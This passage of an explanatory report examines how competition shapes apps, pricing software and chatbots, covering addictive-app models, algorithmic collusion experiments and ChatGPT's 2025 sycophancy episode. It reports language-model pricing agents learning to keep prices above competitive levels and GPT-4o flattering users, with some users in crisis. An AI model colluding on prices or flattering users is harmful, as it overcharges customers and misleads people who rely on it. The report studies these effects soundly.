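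The court also rejected the claim that the apps had become worse. In surveys, users said they wanted more posts from friends, but when Facebook raised or lowered the number of these posts by 20 percent, time in the app barely changed. The court concluded that users really seemed to want Reels.

That conclusion treats time in the app as a measure of what people want, but time is also a proxy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) observe that many users seem to regret the time they spend on such platforms. They suggest that even a company that sincerely tries to please its users can misread their clicks if people's choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection. The lower quitting rate is better evidence that users valued Reels, though people also keep habits they would like to break.

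Competition brought users fewer ads, at least on Reels. The gain to users was probably small, since when Facebook showed some users no ads at all, they spent only 7 percent more time in the app.

### When rivalry makes apps more addictive

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models how competition might produce apps that people use more but like less. In the model, each company offers a free app, earns money in proportion to the time people spend in it, and chooses how addictive to make it. A more addictive app is less worth joining, but each further minute in it is more tempting. Features such as intrusive notifications and infinite scrolling may work this way. A user first decides which apps to join, knowing how addictive each one is, and then divides a limited amount of time among them.

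In one of their examples, a user who spends time *a* in an app with addictiveness *d* gets a benefit of

1 − *e*^(−(*a* − *d*)),

and each unit of time costs the user 0.5, because the user could have done something else with it. Raising *d* by 0.1 means that the user needs 0.1 more time in the app to get the same benefit. The table solves this example for a user with little time available and for one with twice as much.

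| Time available | Apps | Addictiveness *d* | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One app | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | Two apps, one owner | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | Two competing apps | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | One app | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | Two apps, one owner | 0 | 0.29 |
| 1 | Two competing apps | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A user with 0.5 units of time would spend all of it in the two apps even if they weren't addictive, so a single owner of both has nothing to gain by making them addictive. But if the apps compete, each can take time from the other by becoming a little more addictive. Both do this until the user is about to drop one. Each app ends up with 0.25 units of time, the same as if neither were addictive, and the user is worse off.

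A user with one unit of time and only one app would spend about 0.69 of it there if the app weren't addictive. The owner therefore raises the app's addictiveness, *d*, until the user spends the whole unit there and the app is barely worth joining. A competitor makes the user better off, because the user can drop an app that becomes too addictive and still have the other. In this example, the user would be better off still if one company owned both apps, since together they fill the user's time without any addictive features. If the user had more time, the common owner would also raise *d*.

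Ichihashi and Kim prove, for a wide range of benefit functions, that when users' time is scarce enough, competing apps are more addictive than jointly owned ones and leave users worse off. Competition does no harm, and may help, if users have plenty of time. Adding more apps has a similar effect to reducing the time available, because each app has a smaller share of users' time to lose.

The proof assumes that people can use several apps at once. If they had to choose just one, apps would compete by offering a better service, and addictiveness would fall to zero. It also assumes that addictive features make the service worse. If a feature both pleases people and holds their attention, competition produces more of it and users gain. The basic model further assumes that an owner with nothing to gain from addictiveness will avoid it. This assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost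 money to develop. Once that cost is high enough, competing apps become so addictive that their owners would all earn more if they could agree on a limit.

As in the model, people use several social apps at once, and List's participants moved much of their time from one to another. The model fits Reels less well, because in the model an addictive feature makes an app less attractive to join, while people with Reels were less likely to quit Instagram. Either they valued Reels, or they didn't foresee its effect on them as well as the model's user does.

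Ichihashi and Kim also examined limits on screen time. A cap on total time can make apps less addictive, because companies can no longer gain by keeping people online longer. With two or more apps, the cap cannot remove addictive features completely, because the apps still compete for the permitted hours. In the model, people also won't adopt a cap on their own, even if everyone would benefit, because one person's limit doesn't change how companies design their apps.

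A company that charges for its app instead of selling ads has no incentive to make it addictive. Users may still be worse off because they have to pay. If their total time online would be the same either way, in the model they are better off with free, addictive apps than with paid ones. Addictive apps make extra time more tempting, so a user who drops one app gains more from spending the freed time on the other. Each company must therefore offer users more to keep them.

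### Fewer ads to keep users coming back

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, an app holds attention by lowering its quality. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models an app that can also hold attention by giving up revenue, for example by showing fewer ads.

In one example, Instagram earns 1 unit each day that a user opens the app, and the user does so on 60 percent of days. Instagram can make a one-time sacrifice of 6 units to raise the user's interest, after which the user opens the app on 90 percent of days. Future income counts for 5 percent less with each day of delay. Leaving the user at 60 percent is worth 12.4 units to Instagram and making the sacrifice is worth 12.1, so Instagram doesn't make it.

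Suppose Instagram's competitors become more addictive. A user who skips Instagram for a day may get hooked on another app, which halves the chance that they return the next day. Instagram now loses more when the user skips a day, so it makes the sacrifice, which is worth about 10.7 to it, compared with about 9.4 for leaving the user's interest alone. The user then opens Instagram on about 82 percent of days, more than before the competitors changed.

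Competition from an addictive app can therefore lead other apps to show users fewer ads, much as Meta decided to show fewer ads on Reels. But Calvano and colleagues describe the higher level of interest as addiction to Instagram, so users see fewer ads for a while and then have a stronger habit. The result also depends heavily on the example's numbers, because Instagram's two options start out almost equal in value and a small change can reverse which one it prefers.

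In both models, competition can make a company try harder to hold people's attention. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, this happens when users have little spare time, and the users get nothing in return. When users have plenty of time, a single app can be more addictive than either of two competing apps.

### Competition among creators

People who make posts and videos also compete for the feed's recommendations. They adapt to whatever the ranking rewards, as language models do when researchers train them on audience approval. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) showed that this adaptation can leave users worse off under engagement ranking than if the platform picked posts at random.

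In one model of content recommendation, creators can invest in quality, which takes a lot of effort, or in tricks such as clickbait, which take little. Both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks. The platform recommends the post with the highest predicted engagement, as long as the user would rather see it than nothing.

Suppose a plain post is worth 1 to a user, each unit of quality adds 1, and each trick takes away 1. If tricks take almost no effort, a creator who makes a post of quality 3 can add nearly four tricks before the user loses interest. Creators who leave out tricks lose the recommendation to those who use them, so users get almost nothing from even the best posts. If the app recommends posts at random, neither tricks nor quality improves a creator's chances, so creators make plain posts and the user gets 1 from each.

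Random feeds remove the reward for good work as well as for tricks, so they are not always better than engagement ranking. In some cases, engagement ranking raises quality enough to outweigh the tricks. Immorlica and colleagues found that quality and tricks tend to rise together, both in the model and in Twitter data. Making tricks harder can even lower the average quality of what users see.

Creators would compete with each other in the same way on a platform that had no rivals. Competition between platforms might reduce the harm, because people who get little from one feed can leave for another. But if every platform ranks by engagement, those people may find the same tricks on the next one.

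### Young users in court

Lawsuits in the United States concern whether social media companies harmed young people by making their apps hard to put down. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their apps as a child. The verdict came a day after another in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the Los Angeles award at $6 million.

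Meta and Google asked the judge to overturn the verdict, but the judge refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Jury selection in another Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snapchat's owner Snap, began on October 28 (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). The two plaintiffs blame features including endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, which count how many days in a row two friends have messaged each other.

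The Los Angeles verdict concerns what the companies' designs did to one user and does not establish that competition led the companies to choose those designs. A company with no competitors would have just as much reason to use endless scrolling. Competition may better explain streaks, because they penalize a teenager for spending the day on a different app, but a monopolist would also want its users to return daily.

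The plaintiffs used the apps, so their injuries are not third-party costs in the way that exhaust from a car that wrongly passed inspection is. A closer example is the cost of dealing with students' mental health problems, over which Seattle's public schools sued several social media companies in 2023. The schools bear that cost whether or not they use the apps.

### Angrier politics on Twitter

A feed can also harm people who never open it, by changing how its users see them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They had 806 users install a browser extension that collected about ten tweets from the top of each person's ranked feed and about ten of the latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated tweets from both sets, including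 how each one made them feel.

In the ranked feed, 62 percent of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. Hostility toward the other political side appeared in 46 percent of political tweets in the ranked feed and 38 percent in the chronological one. Readers also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side.

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but not the political ones. This fits Immorlica and colleagues' account, in which engagement reflects both what people like and what merely provokes them. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell. But the new ranking may also have shown people more tweets they agreed with, which could harm public debate in a different way.

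The comparison shows how engagement ranking affects people's immediate reactions, at least among those willing to install the extension. It doesn't measure the effect of competition, because both sets of tweets came from the same company at the same time. A Twitter without competitors would also have had reason to rank by engagement. Competition would be the cause only if the company ranked more aggressively, or refused to tone the ranking down, because it feared losing users to rivals. Zuckerberg's reluctance to reduce interaction on Facebook is some evidence of such a fear, though he may equally have feared that people would lose interest.

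### Users who wish the app didn't exist

An app can make people who don't use it worse off when everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured this loss among more than 1,000 American college students, using offers that could involve real money. They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. They then asked how much students would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone in the group to deactivate together.

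On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if others stayed. By the usual measure, both apps are worth a lot to their users. But users would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

These figures imply a large cost to non-users. Compared with an ordinary month on TikTok, the average user is $59 worse off if they alone leave and $28 better off if everyone leaves. Being the only one off TikTok is therefore $87 worse than everyone being off it. For Instagram the difference is $57. These are averages for students, whose social lives may depend on the apps more than other people's do, and a month is too short for a group to develop other ways of keeping in touch.

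A single social network could create this trap without competitors. A second one may make it worse, because a student whose friends are split between two apps has to join both or miss something. A less harmful rival could also offer a way out if friends moved to it together, but a student who switches or quits first misses out alone. Schemes in which a whole class or school gives up an app together therefore have a better chance than appeals to individual willpower.

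## Pricing software: when algorithms soften competition

Software that sets prices can weaken competition, whereas rivalry made delivery apps and social feeds push harder for customers. Each seller sets its software to raise its own profit, and in a market with few sellers, profits may be highest when no seller undercuts the others. Customers then pay more. Their loss is not a third-party cost, because they take part in the sale, but they have no say in how the software sets the price.

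One owner of two shops would charge more than two rival owners would, so researchers measure how far pricing software moves prices from the rivals' level toward the single owner's.

### Two programs that learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers of similar products, each of which costs 1 to make. Out of 100 potential customers, a seller gets

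100 × *e*^((2 − own price)/0.25) ÷ [*e*^((2 − own price)/0.25) + *e*^((2 − rival's price)/0.25) + 1],

where the final 1 represents people who buy nothing. If each seller charges whatever earns it the most given the other's price, both charge 1.47 and earn about 22, and 6 of the 100 customers buy nothing. A single owner of both products would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 on each, and 27 customers would buy nothing.

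Each seller in the simulation uses *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. The program can charge any of 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97, and it remembers only the two prices from the period before. It keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices and a column for each price it could charge next. Each cell holds a number, *Q*, which estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program updates one cell:

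new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit + *δ* × highest *Q* in the next row).

Here *α* sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and *δ* sets how much the future counts. Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95 and a cell holds 600. The seller earns 32, and the new prices lead to a row whose best cell holds 620. Based on this experience, the choice is worth 32 + 0.95 × 620 = 621, so the cell rises from 600 to about 603.

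The program learns mostly by experimenting. At first it picks every price at random. In the case Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, it still does so 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2 percent of the time after a million. When it isn't picking at random, it charges the price with the highest *Q* in the current row. The two programs can't communicate, and their code contains no instruction to cooperate.

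The researchers ran 1,000 markets for each combination of settings and usually stopped a market once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. Profits were 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the level a single owner would earn, and 85 percent in the main case. Programs with no memory of past prices, or with no weight on future profit, stayed fairly close to the competitive outcome, as we'd expect if the high prices depend on each program's reaction to the other's past behavior.

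### What happens after a price cut

Calvano and colleagues observed those reactions directly by waiting until prices had settled and then forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78, a common outcome, and earn about 32 each. A seller that cuts its price to 1.62 earns about 35 for that period under the demand formula, or 10 percent more.

In the next period the other program drops its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. The program that made the cut, now back in control of its own price, also charges a low price, slightly above its rival's. Each seller earns only about 25. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut lowers the seller's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and is unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

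Economists call the spell of low prices a *punishment*, and many reserve "collusion" for high prices sustained by such punishments. Each program only picks the highest number in one row of its table. But the programs' experiments have filled the table with numbers that make a low price lead to more low prices for a while, so undercutting is unprofitable.

The programs also learn to return to high prices after a cut. Each keeps experimenting for a long time, so if a single cut led to low prices forever, both would soon be stuck there. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) found that Q-learning sellers that take turns changing their prices can also learn to collude. When they have more prices to choose from, they more often settle into cycles that still keep prices above the competitive level.

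### Would anyone use such a program?

The programs took between 400,000 and several million periods to learn. If each price lasts five minutes, 850,000 periods is about eight years. Prices start to rise well before learning ends, and Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms could train their programs in advance. But when they paired each trained program with a new partner, the extra profit fell from 85 percent of the possible gain to about 20 percent. The profit then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

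den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argued that this is still far too slow. With *δ* at 0.95, a unit of profit 165 periods from now is worth about 0.02 percent of a unit today, so a seller has almost nothing to gain from prices that rise 400,000 periods later. They also objected that both sellers run the same program, with the same settings, from the same moment. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that so much synchronization suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

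A seller may also do better with different software. den Boer and colleagues tested a simple rule called Exp3, which charges a price more often if it has earned well and ignores the rival's past prices. On a scale from 0 for competitive profit to 1 for a single owner's, two very patient Q-learning sellers earned 0.49 each. A seller that switched to Exp3 earned 0.62 and left its rival with 0.26, but if both switched, each earned 0.37. Rivalry over which software to use can therefore undo some of the high prices, much as rivalry over effort lowers both firms' profits in the two-firm model. Here customers would benefit. (Even the 0.37 is no sign of collusion, because most of the prices the programs could choose were above the competitive one.)

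*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano and co-authors, 2023) asks when high prices are collusion and when they are a failure to learn. Programs that start with unrealistically high values in every cell and never experiment at random can get stuck at high prices, even when they have no memory and so cannot punish a rival's price cut. With enough random experiments, programs that lack memory or patience learn to compete, and only those with both keep prices high. The paper also cites work by Frick on a newer kind of learning program that reaches genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning.

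Faster programs weaken the objection about time, but it is still unclear why rivals would choose compatible ones. Customers pay the same high price whether it comes from collusion or from bad learning, but the cause affects how long the price lasts. A seller whose program has learned badly will start cutting prices once it discovers that the cuts would be profitable.

### Raising prices by reacting faster

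Prices can also rise without any punishment. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay modeled sellers that compete with pricing rules instead of single prices. In the simplest case, one seller reacts faster than the other.

Suppose each of two sellers sells 28 − 3 × (own price) + 2 × (rival's price) units and has no costs. If they set prices at the same time, each charges $7 and earns $147. Now one seller buys software that resets its price every hour, while the other changes its price once a week. The software sets whatever price earns the most given the rival's current price, so it raises its price by 33 cents for every dollar the slower seller adds.

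The slow seller can predict that its rival's price will soon follow its own up or down. Raising its price therefore now loses it fewer customers, and cutting its price wins it fewer. Its best choice is $8, and the software then sets the rival's price at $7.33. The slow seller earns $149 and the fast one $161.

Both sellers gain and customers pay more, although each seller acts only in its own interest. The effect is modest in this example, since a single owner would charge $14. If the second seller buys the same software and both keep resetting their prices by this simple rule, prices return to $7.

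### German gas stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the effects of pricing software at gas stations in Germany, where it became widely available in 2017. German stations have to report every price change, so the researchers could see the prices, but they couldn't see which stations had bought the software.

In their January 2021 working paper, Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted pricing software by looking for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks of each other. About 30 percent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017, which fits the software's arrival.

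Stations that adopted the software may have differed from others in ways that also affect profit. An ambitious manager might buy the software and also run a better station in other respects. The researchers therefore used an *instrument*, something that makes adoption more likely but should not otherwise affect a station's margin. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, because headquarters can subsidize it and train staff to use it. The results would be misleading if brands also changed their pricing in other ways when they promoted the software.

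Margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted it. Better demand prediction should have raised margins at stations without competitors too, so the increase seems to come from the software's effect on competition.

The 2024 abstract doesn't include effect sizes, so the figures here are from the 2021 working paper, which reports an earlier version of the analysis. Margins rose by 0.9 euro cents per liter at adopting stations with a competitor in the same ZIP code. In two-station markets, margins rose by 3.2 cents, or about 38 percent, where both stations adopted, and didn't change where only one did. Adopting stations without competitors lowered their highest prices.

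In the working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cuts, but not its price increases. The delay fits gradual learning better than Brown and MacKay's mechanism, which should take effect as soon as one seller reacts faster, even if the other hasn't adopted. But the researchers never saw the software's code, so they can't rule out that managers learned and changed the settings themselves.

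### One price increase a day

Before April 2026, a typical German gas station raised its prices seven or eight times a day. Since April 1, a new rule has allowed only one increase a day, at noon. According to *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule* (2026), a study by the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE) and ZEW Mannheim, gasoline margins then rose by about six cents per liter. Diesel prices were too volatile for a reliable estimate.

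The study covers about 15,000 stations for two weeks before and two weeks after the rule began. Fuel prices were also reacting to the war in Iran, gasoline prices with a delay. If stations were still passing on higher wholesale prices when the rule began, it did not cause all of the six cents.

The rule might raise margins even if people set every price by hand. A station that cuts its price at two in the afternoon can't raise it again until noon the next day, so mistakes are expensive and stations have reason to start high. Smaller chains and independent stations, which customers often count on for low prices, raised their margins most. Justus Haucap, DICE's director, who co-wrote the study, suggested that large chains held back for fear of antitrust scrutiny.

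DICE's result suggests that trying to lower prices by limiting how often sellers can raise them is risky. The six cents doesn't measure how much algorithms add to the price, because DICE did not compare stations that use pricing software with stations that don't. The rule also still lets software match a rival's cut within minutes, the behavior that Assad and colleagues observed.

### Language models as price setters

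Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, don't need years of practice in a market because they have already learned from huge amounts of text, including economics textbooks. Companies including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI in pricing.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each copy received up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximize the user's long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation or that the competitor was also software.

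The researchers compared two sets of instructions. The first warned, in effect, against doing anything that "undermines profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Both led to prices above the competitive price of 1.47. Prices averaged 1.69 under the second set and were higher still under the first, which also brought profits close to what a single owner would earn.

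With the first set, the models' notes more often gave avoiding a price war as a goal. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its next price was about 0.04 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. These changes are small, but they are better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

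When one seller used the first instructions and its rival used the second, the more aggressive seller earned more, though both still charged above the competitive price. The researchers also told the models that early profit was better than late profit, which should make punishments a weaker deterrent. Prices barely changed, and price wars came up more often in the notes.

In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the first instructions. The average price was 1.79, and profits were a little under halfway from the competitive level to the single owner's. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports the same difference between the two sets of instructions with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1, though the results were less monopolistic than GPT-4's. The effect has therefore persisted across models, but its size varies.

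Most of these experiments pair a model with a copy of itself. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the sellers differ, mainly using DeepSeek-R1. Two patient copies charged 22 percent above the competitive price. That gap fell to 10 percent when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and to 8 percent when the model faced a Q-learning program that kept adapting. A large and a small version of the model still reached 21 percent, because the small one followed the large one's lead.

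Softer competition between algorithms can also hurt sellers. Fish and colleagues also had language models bid against each other in first-price auctions. When the instructions stressed that low bids raise profit, each bidder kept an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 percent when the instructions stressed that high bids win. In an ad auction, the lower bids would reduce the publisher's revenue.

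### Shared software and the law

Antitrust law mostly targets agreements between competitors, but two pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without making one, and their owners may not know. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it answered that it wouldn't. Several honest sellers could rely on that answer and still overcharge their customers. The case is simpler when models can exchange messages, since some models running simulated shops have explicitly agreed on prices.

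Algorithms can also soften competition more simply when competitors send their data to the same company. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave it private information about their leases and that it used this information to recommend rents to all of them. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage did not admit wrongdoing but agreed to stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and to train its models on private data only if the data is at least a year old.

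States have also passed their own laws. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates their rents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers shared pricing algorithms in any industry. It prohibits businesses from using them as part of an agreement to restrain trade or pressuring another business to adopt an algorithm's recommended prices.

Keppo and colleagues see support for the RealPage case in another of their experiments. When one of two sellers had less access to past prices, the price increase fell from 22 to 7 percent. But that experiment gave one seller less data than the other, whereas the settlement restricts the data used for every landlord. The experiment doesn't show whether two programs with equally limited data would also compete harder.

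Shared data may have benefits too. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, notes some evidence that landlords' software makes rents follow the market more closely, which can lower them in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts also give cartel members more reason to undercut each other when they expect high demand.

Neither the settlement nor the two state laws would clearly cover sellers who each run their own language model on public prices. Garra tried two remedies for this. Adding a warning to the models' instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging the sellers for expected damages brought prices close to that level, which suggests that financial penalties work better than warnings.

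### Would more sellers help?

Adding competitors is the usual remedy for high prices, and the table shows what happened when researchers added sellers that used the same software. The prices in the third column are calculated from Calvano and colleagues' demand formula, assuming that all sellers charge the same price.

| Sellers | Q-learning: share of possible extra profit | Price this implies | Competitive price | DeepSeek-R1: price above competitive level |
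|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 1.77 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 64% | 1.66 | 1.37 | 36% |
| 4 | 56% | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% |
| 5 | not reported | – | – | 3% |

With Q-learning, adding a third and fourth seller lowered the price, but four programs still charged more than two sellers would if they competed. With language models, adding a third seller widened the gap between the actual and competitive prices, and only the fifth nearly closed it. This may be partly because three sellers have more to gain from colluding than two. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a third product lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.37 but raises the monopoly price from 1.92 to 2.00.

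A new seller that behaves differently may lower prices more than one using the same software. In Garra's experiment, adding an unpredictable seller pushed prices below the competitive benchmark, a bigger drop than either remedy achieved. When Calvano and colleagues let a seller enter and leave at random, the programs' extra profit fell below 60 percent of what was possible. In German markets with two or three stations, one station without the software was enough to keep margins from rising. Drivers may gain little from a new station if its owner also buys the software.

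Higher prices can also harm people other than the customers who pay them. Fisher lists more non-price competition among the claimed benefits of pricing software. The two-firm model also predicts this, because a higher margin makes each customer worth more effort to win. Competition over clean restrooms is harmless, but when firms compete on delivery speed, customers pay more for each order and pedestrians face more riders in a hurry.

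## Chatbots competing for users

Several companies offer similar chatbots, and a user who dislikes one can switch to another for free. The companies tune their chatbots partly on users' reactions, much as social apps rank posts by engagement. This can encourage *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. There is also a serious argument that competition can protect users, even if no single company shares their goals.

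### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. The model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

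Suppose a user describes a bad business idea. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings (thumbs up or down), while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, even though nobody asked for flattery.

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested the best few on a small share of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations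 going and to praise the user.

OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and worried more about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released HH on April 25 despite the experts' doubts. Its launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the measurements it did have looked good.

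Users complained at once. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Not all of the cases date from the three days HH was in use, and we can't tell from them how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

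OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even if user tests looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

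### Growth or rivalry?

Even without competitors, OpenAI would have had reasons to want people to use ChatGPT more. It had hired a company to measure ChatGPT's audience in early 2023, months after its launch, and it needed billions of dollars from investors. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches this measure because people return to a useful product. Growth is the better-documented motive for releasing HH, since nothing in OpenAI's statements or the employees' accounts links that decision to a particular rival.

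Rivalry is much better documented from autumn 2025. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Platformer reports that Google's Gemini chatbot had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT's use had been flat since the summer.

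In December, after Google released a stronger model, Altman raised OpenAI's alert level to "code red". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These include the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman believed the company had since dealt with the worst effects. The signals had also increased the number of daily users, a gain that a person who worked on GPT-4o described as a "'wow' bump".

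*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a ziyunli blog post, contains more extracts from that article. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. Users liked early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals, but those versions scored little better on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning. Some employees had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

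Some of the evidence points away from rivalry. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI's head of applications denied that GPT-5.2, released ten days after the code red, was a direct result of it. This is plausible, since models take longer than ten days to build. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), the company's research chief says it had used code reds before to focus staff on one goal. A company with no competitors would also worry if its user numbers stopped growing.

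The two motives are hard to separate even in OpenAI's results. OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and several monthly sales targets in 2026, and had trouble keeping subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The sales shortfall followed gains by its rival Anthropic among programmers and businesses. But a subscriber who cancels may have switched to another chatbot or lost interest.

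Competition therefore did more to bring user signals back than to cause the original mistake. It is less clear that the chatbot got worse as a result. OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026. Its remaining fans protested, partly because they found its successor cold, but only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day (Fortune, 2026), so OpenAI gave up little.

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which draws more on what it knows about each user. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the model made 52.5 percent fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine and law. This is the kind of benefit that competition ought to bring. But this figure does not measure sycophancy, because a chatbot can encourage a reckless plan without saying anything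 false.

### Tuning for the leaderboard

Altman's memo also said that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM [A]rena", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. The leaderboard, also known as Chatbot Arena and now just Arena, lets anyone type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It then converts the votes into scores. A model 50 points ahead of another should win about 57 percent of their contests, and one 11 points ahead should win just under 52 percent.

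In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests and found that a few companies were privately testing many versions of a model and then publishing only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting tests on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Academic laboratories tested none privately in the months studied. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard and so has a stake in its rules.

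Picking the best score from many versions of a model raises the result because some versions happen to get more favorable voters and some please voters more. Singh and colleagues tested both effects. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions added about 50 points.

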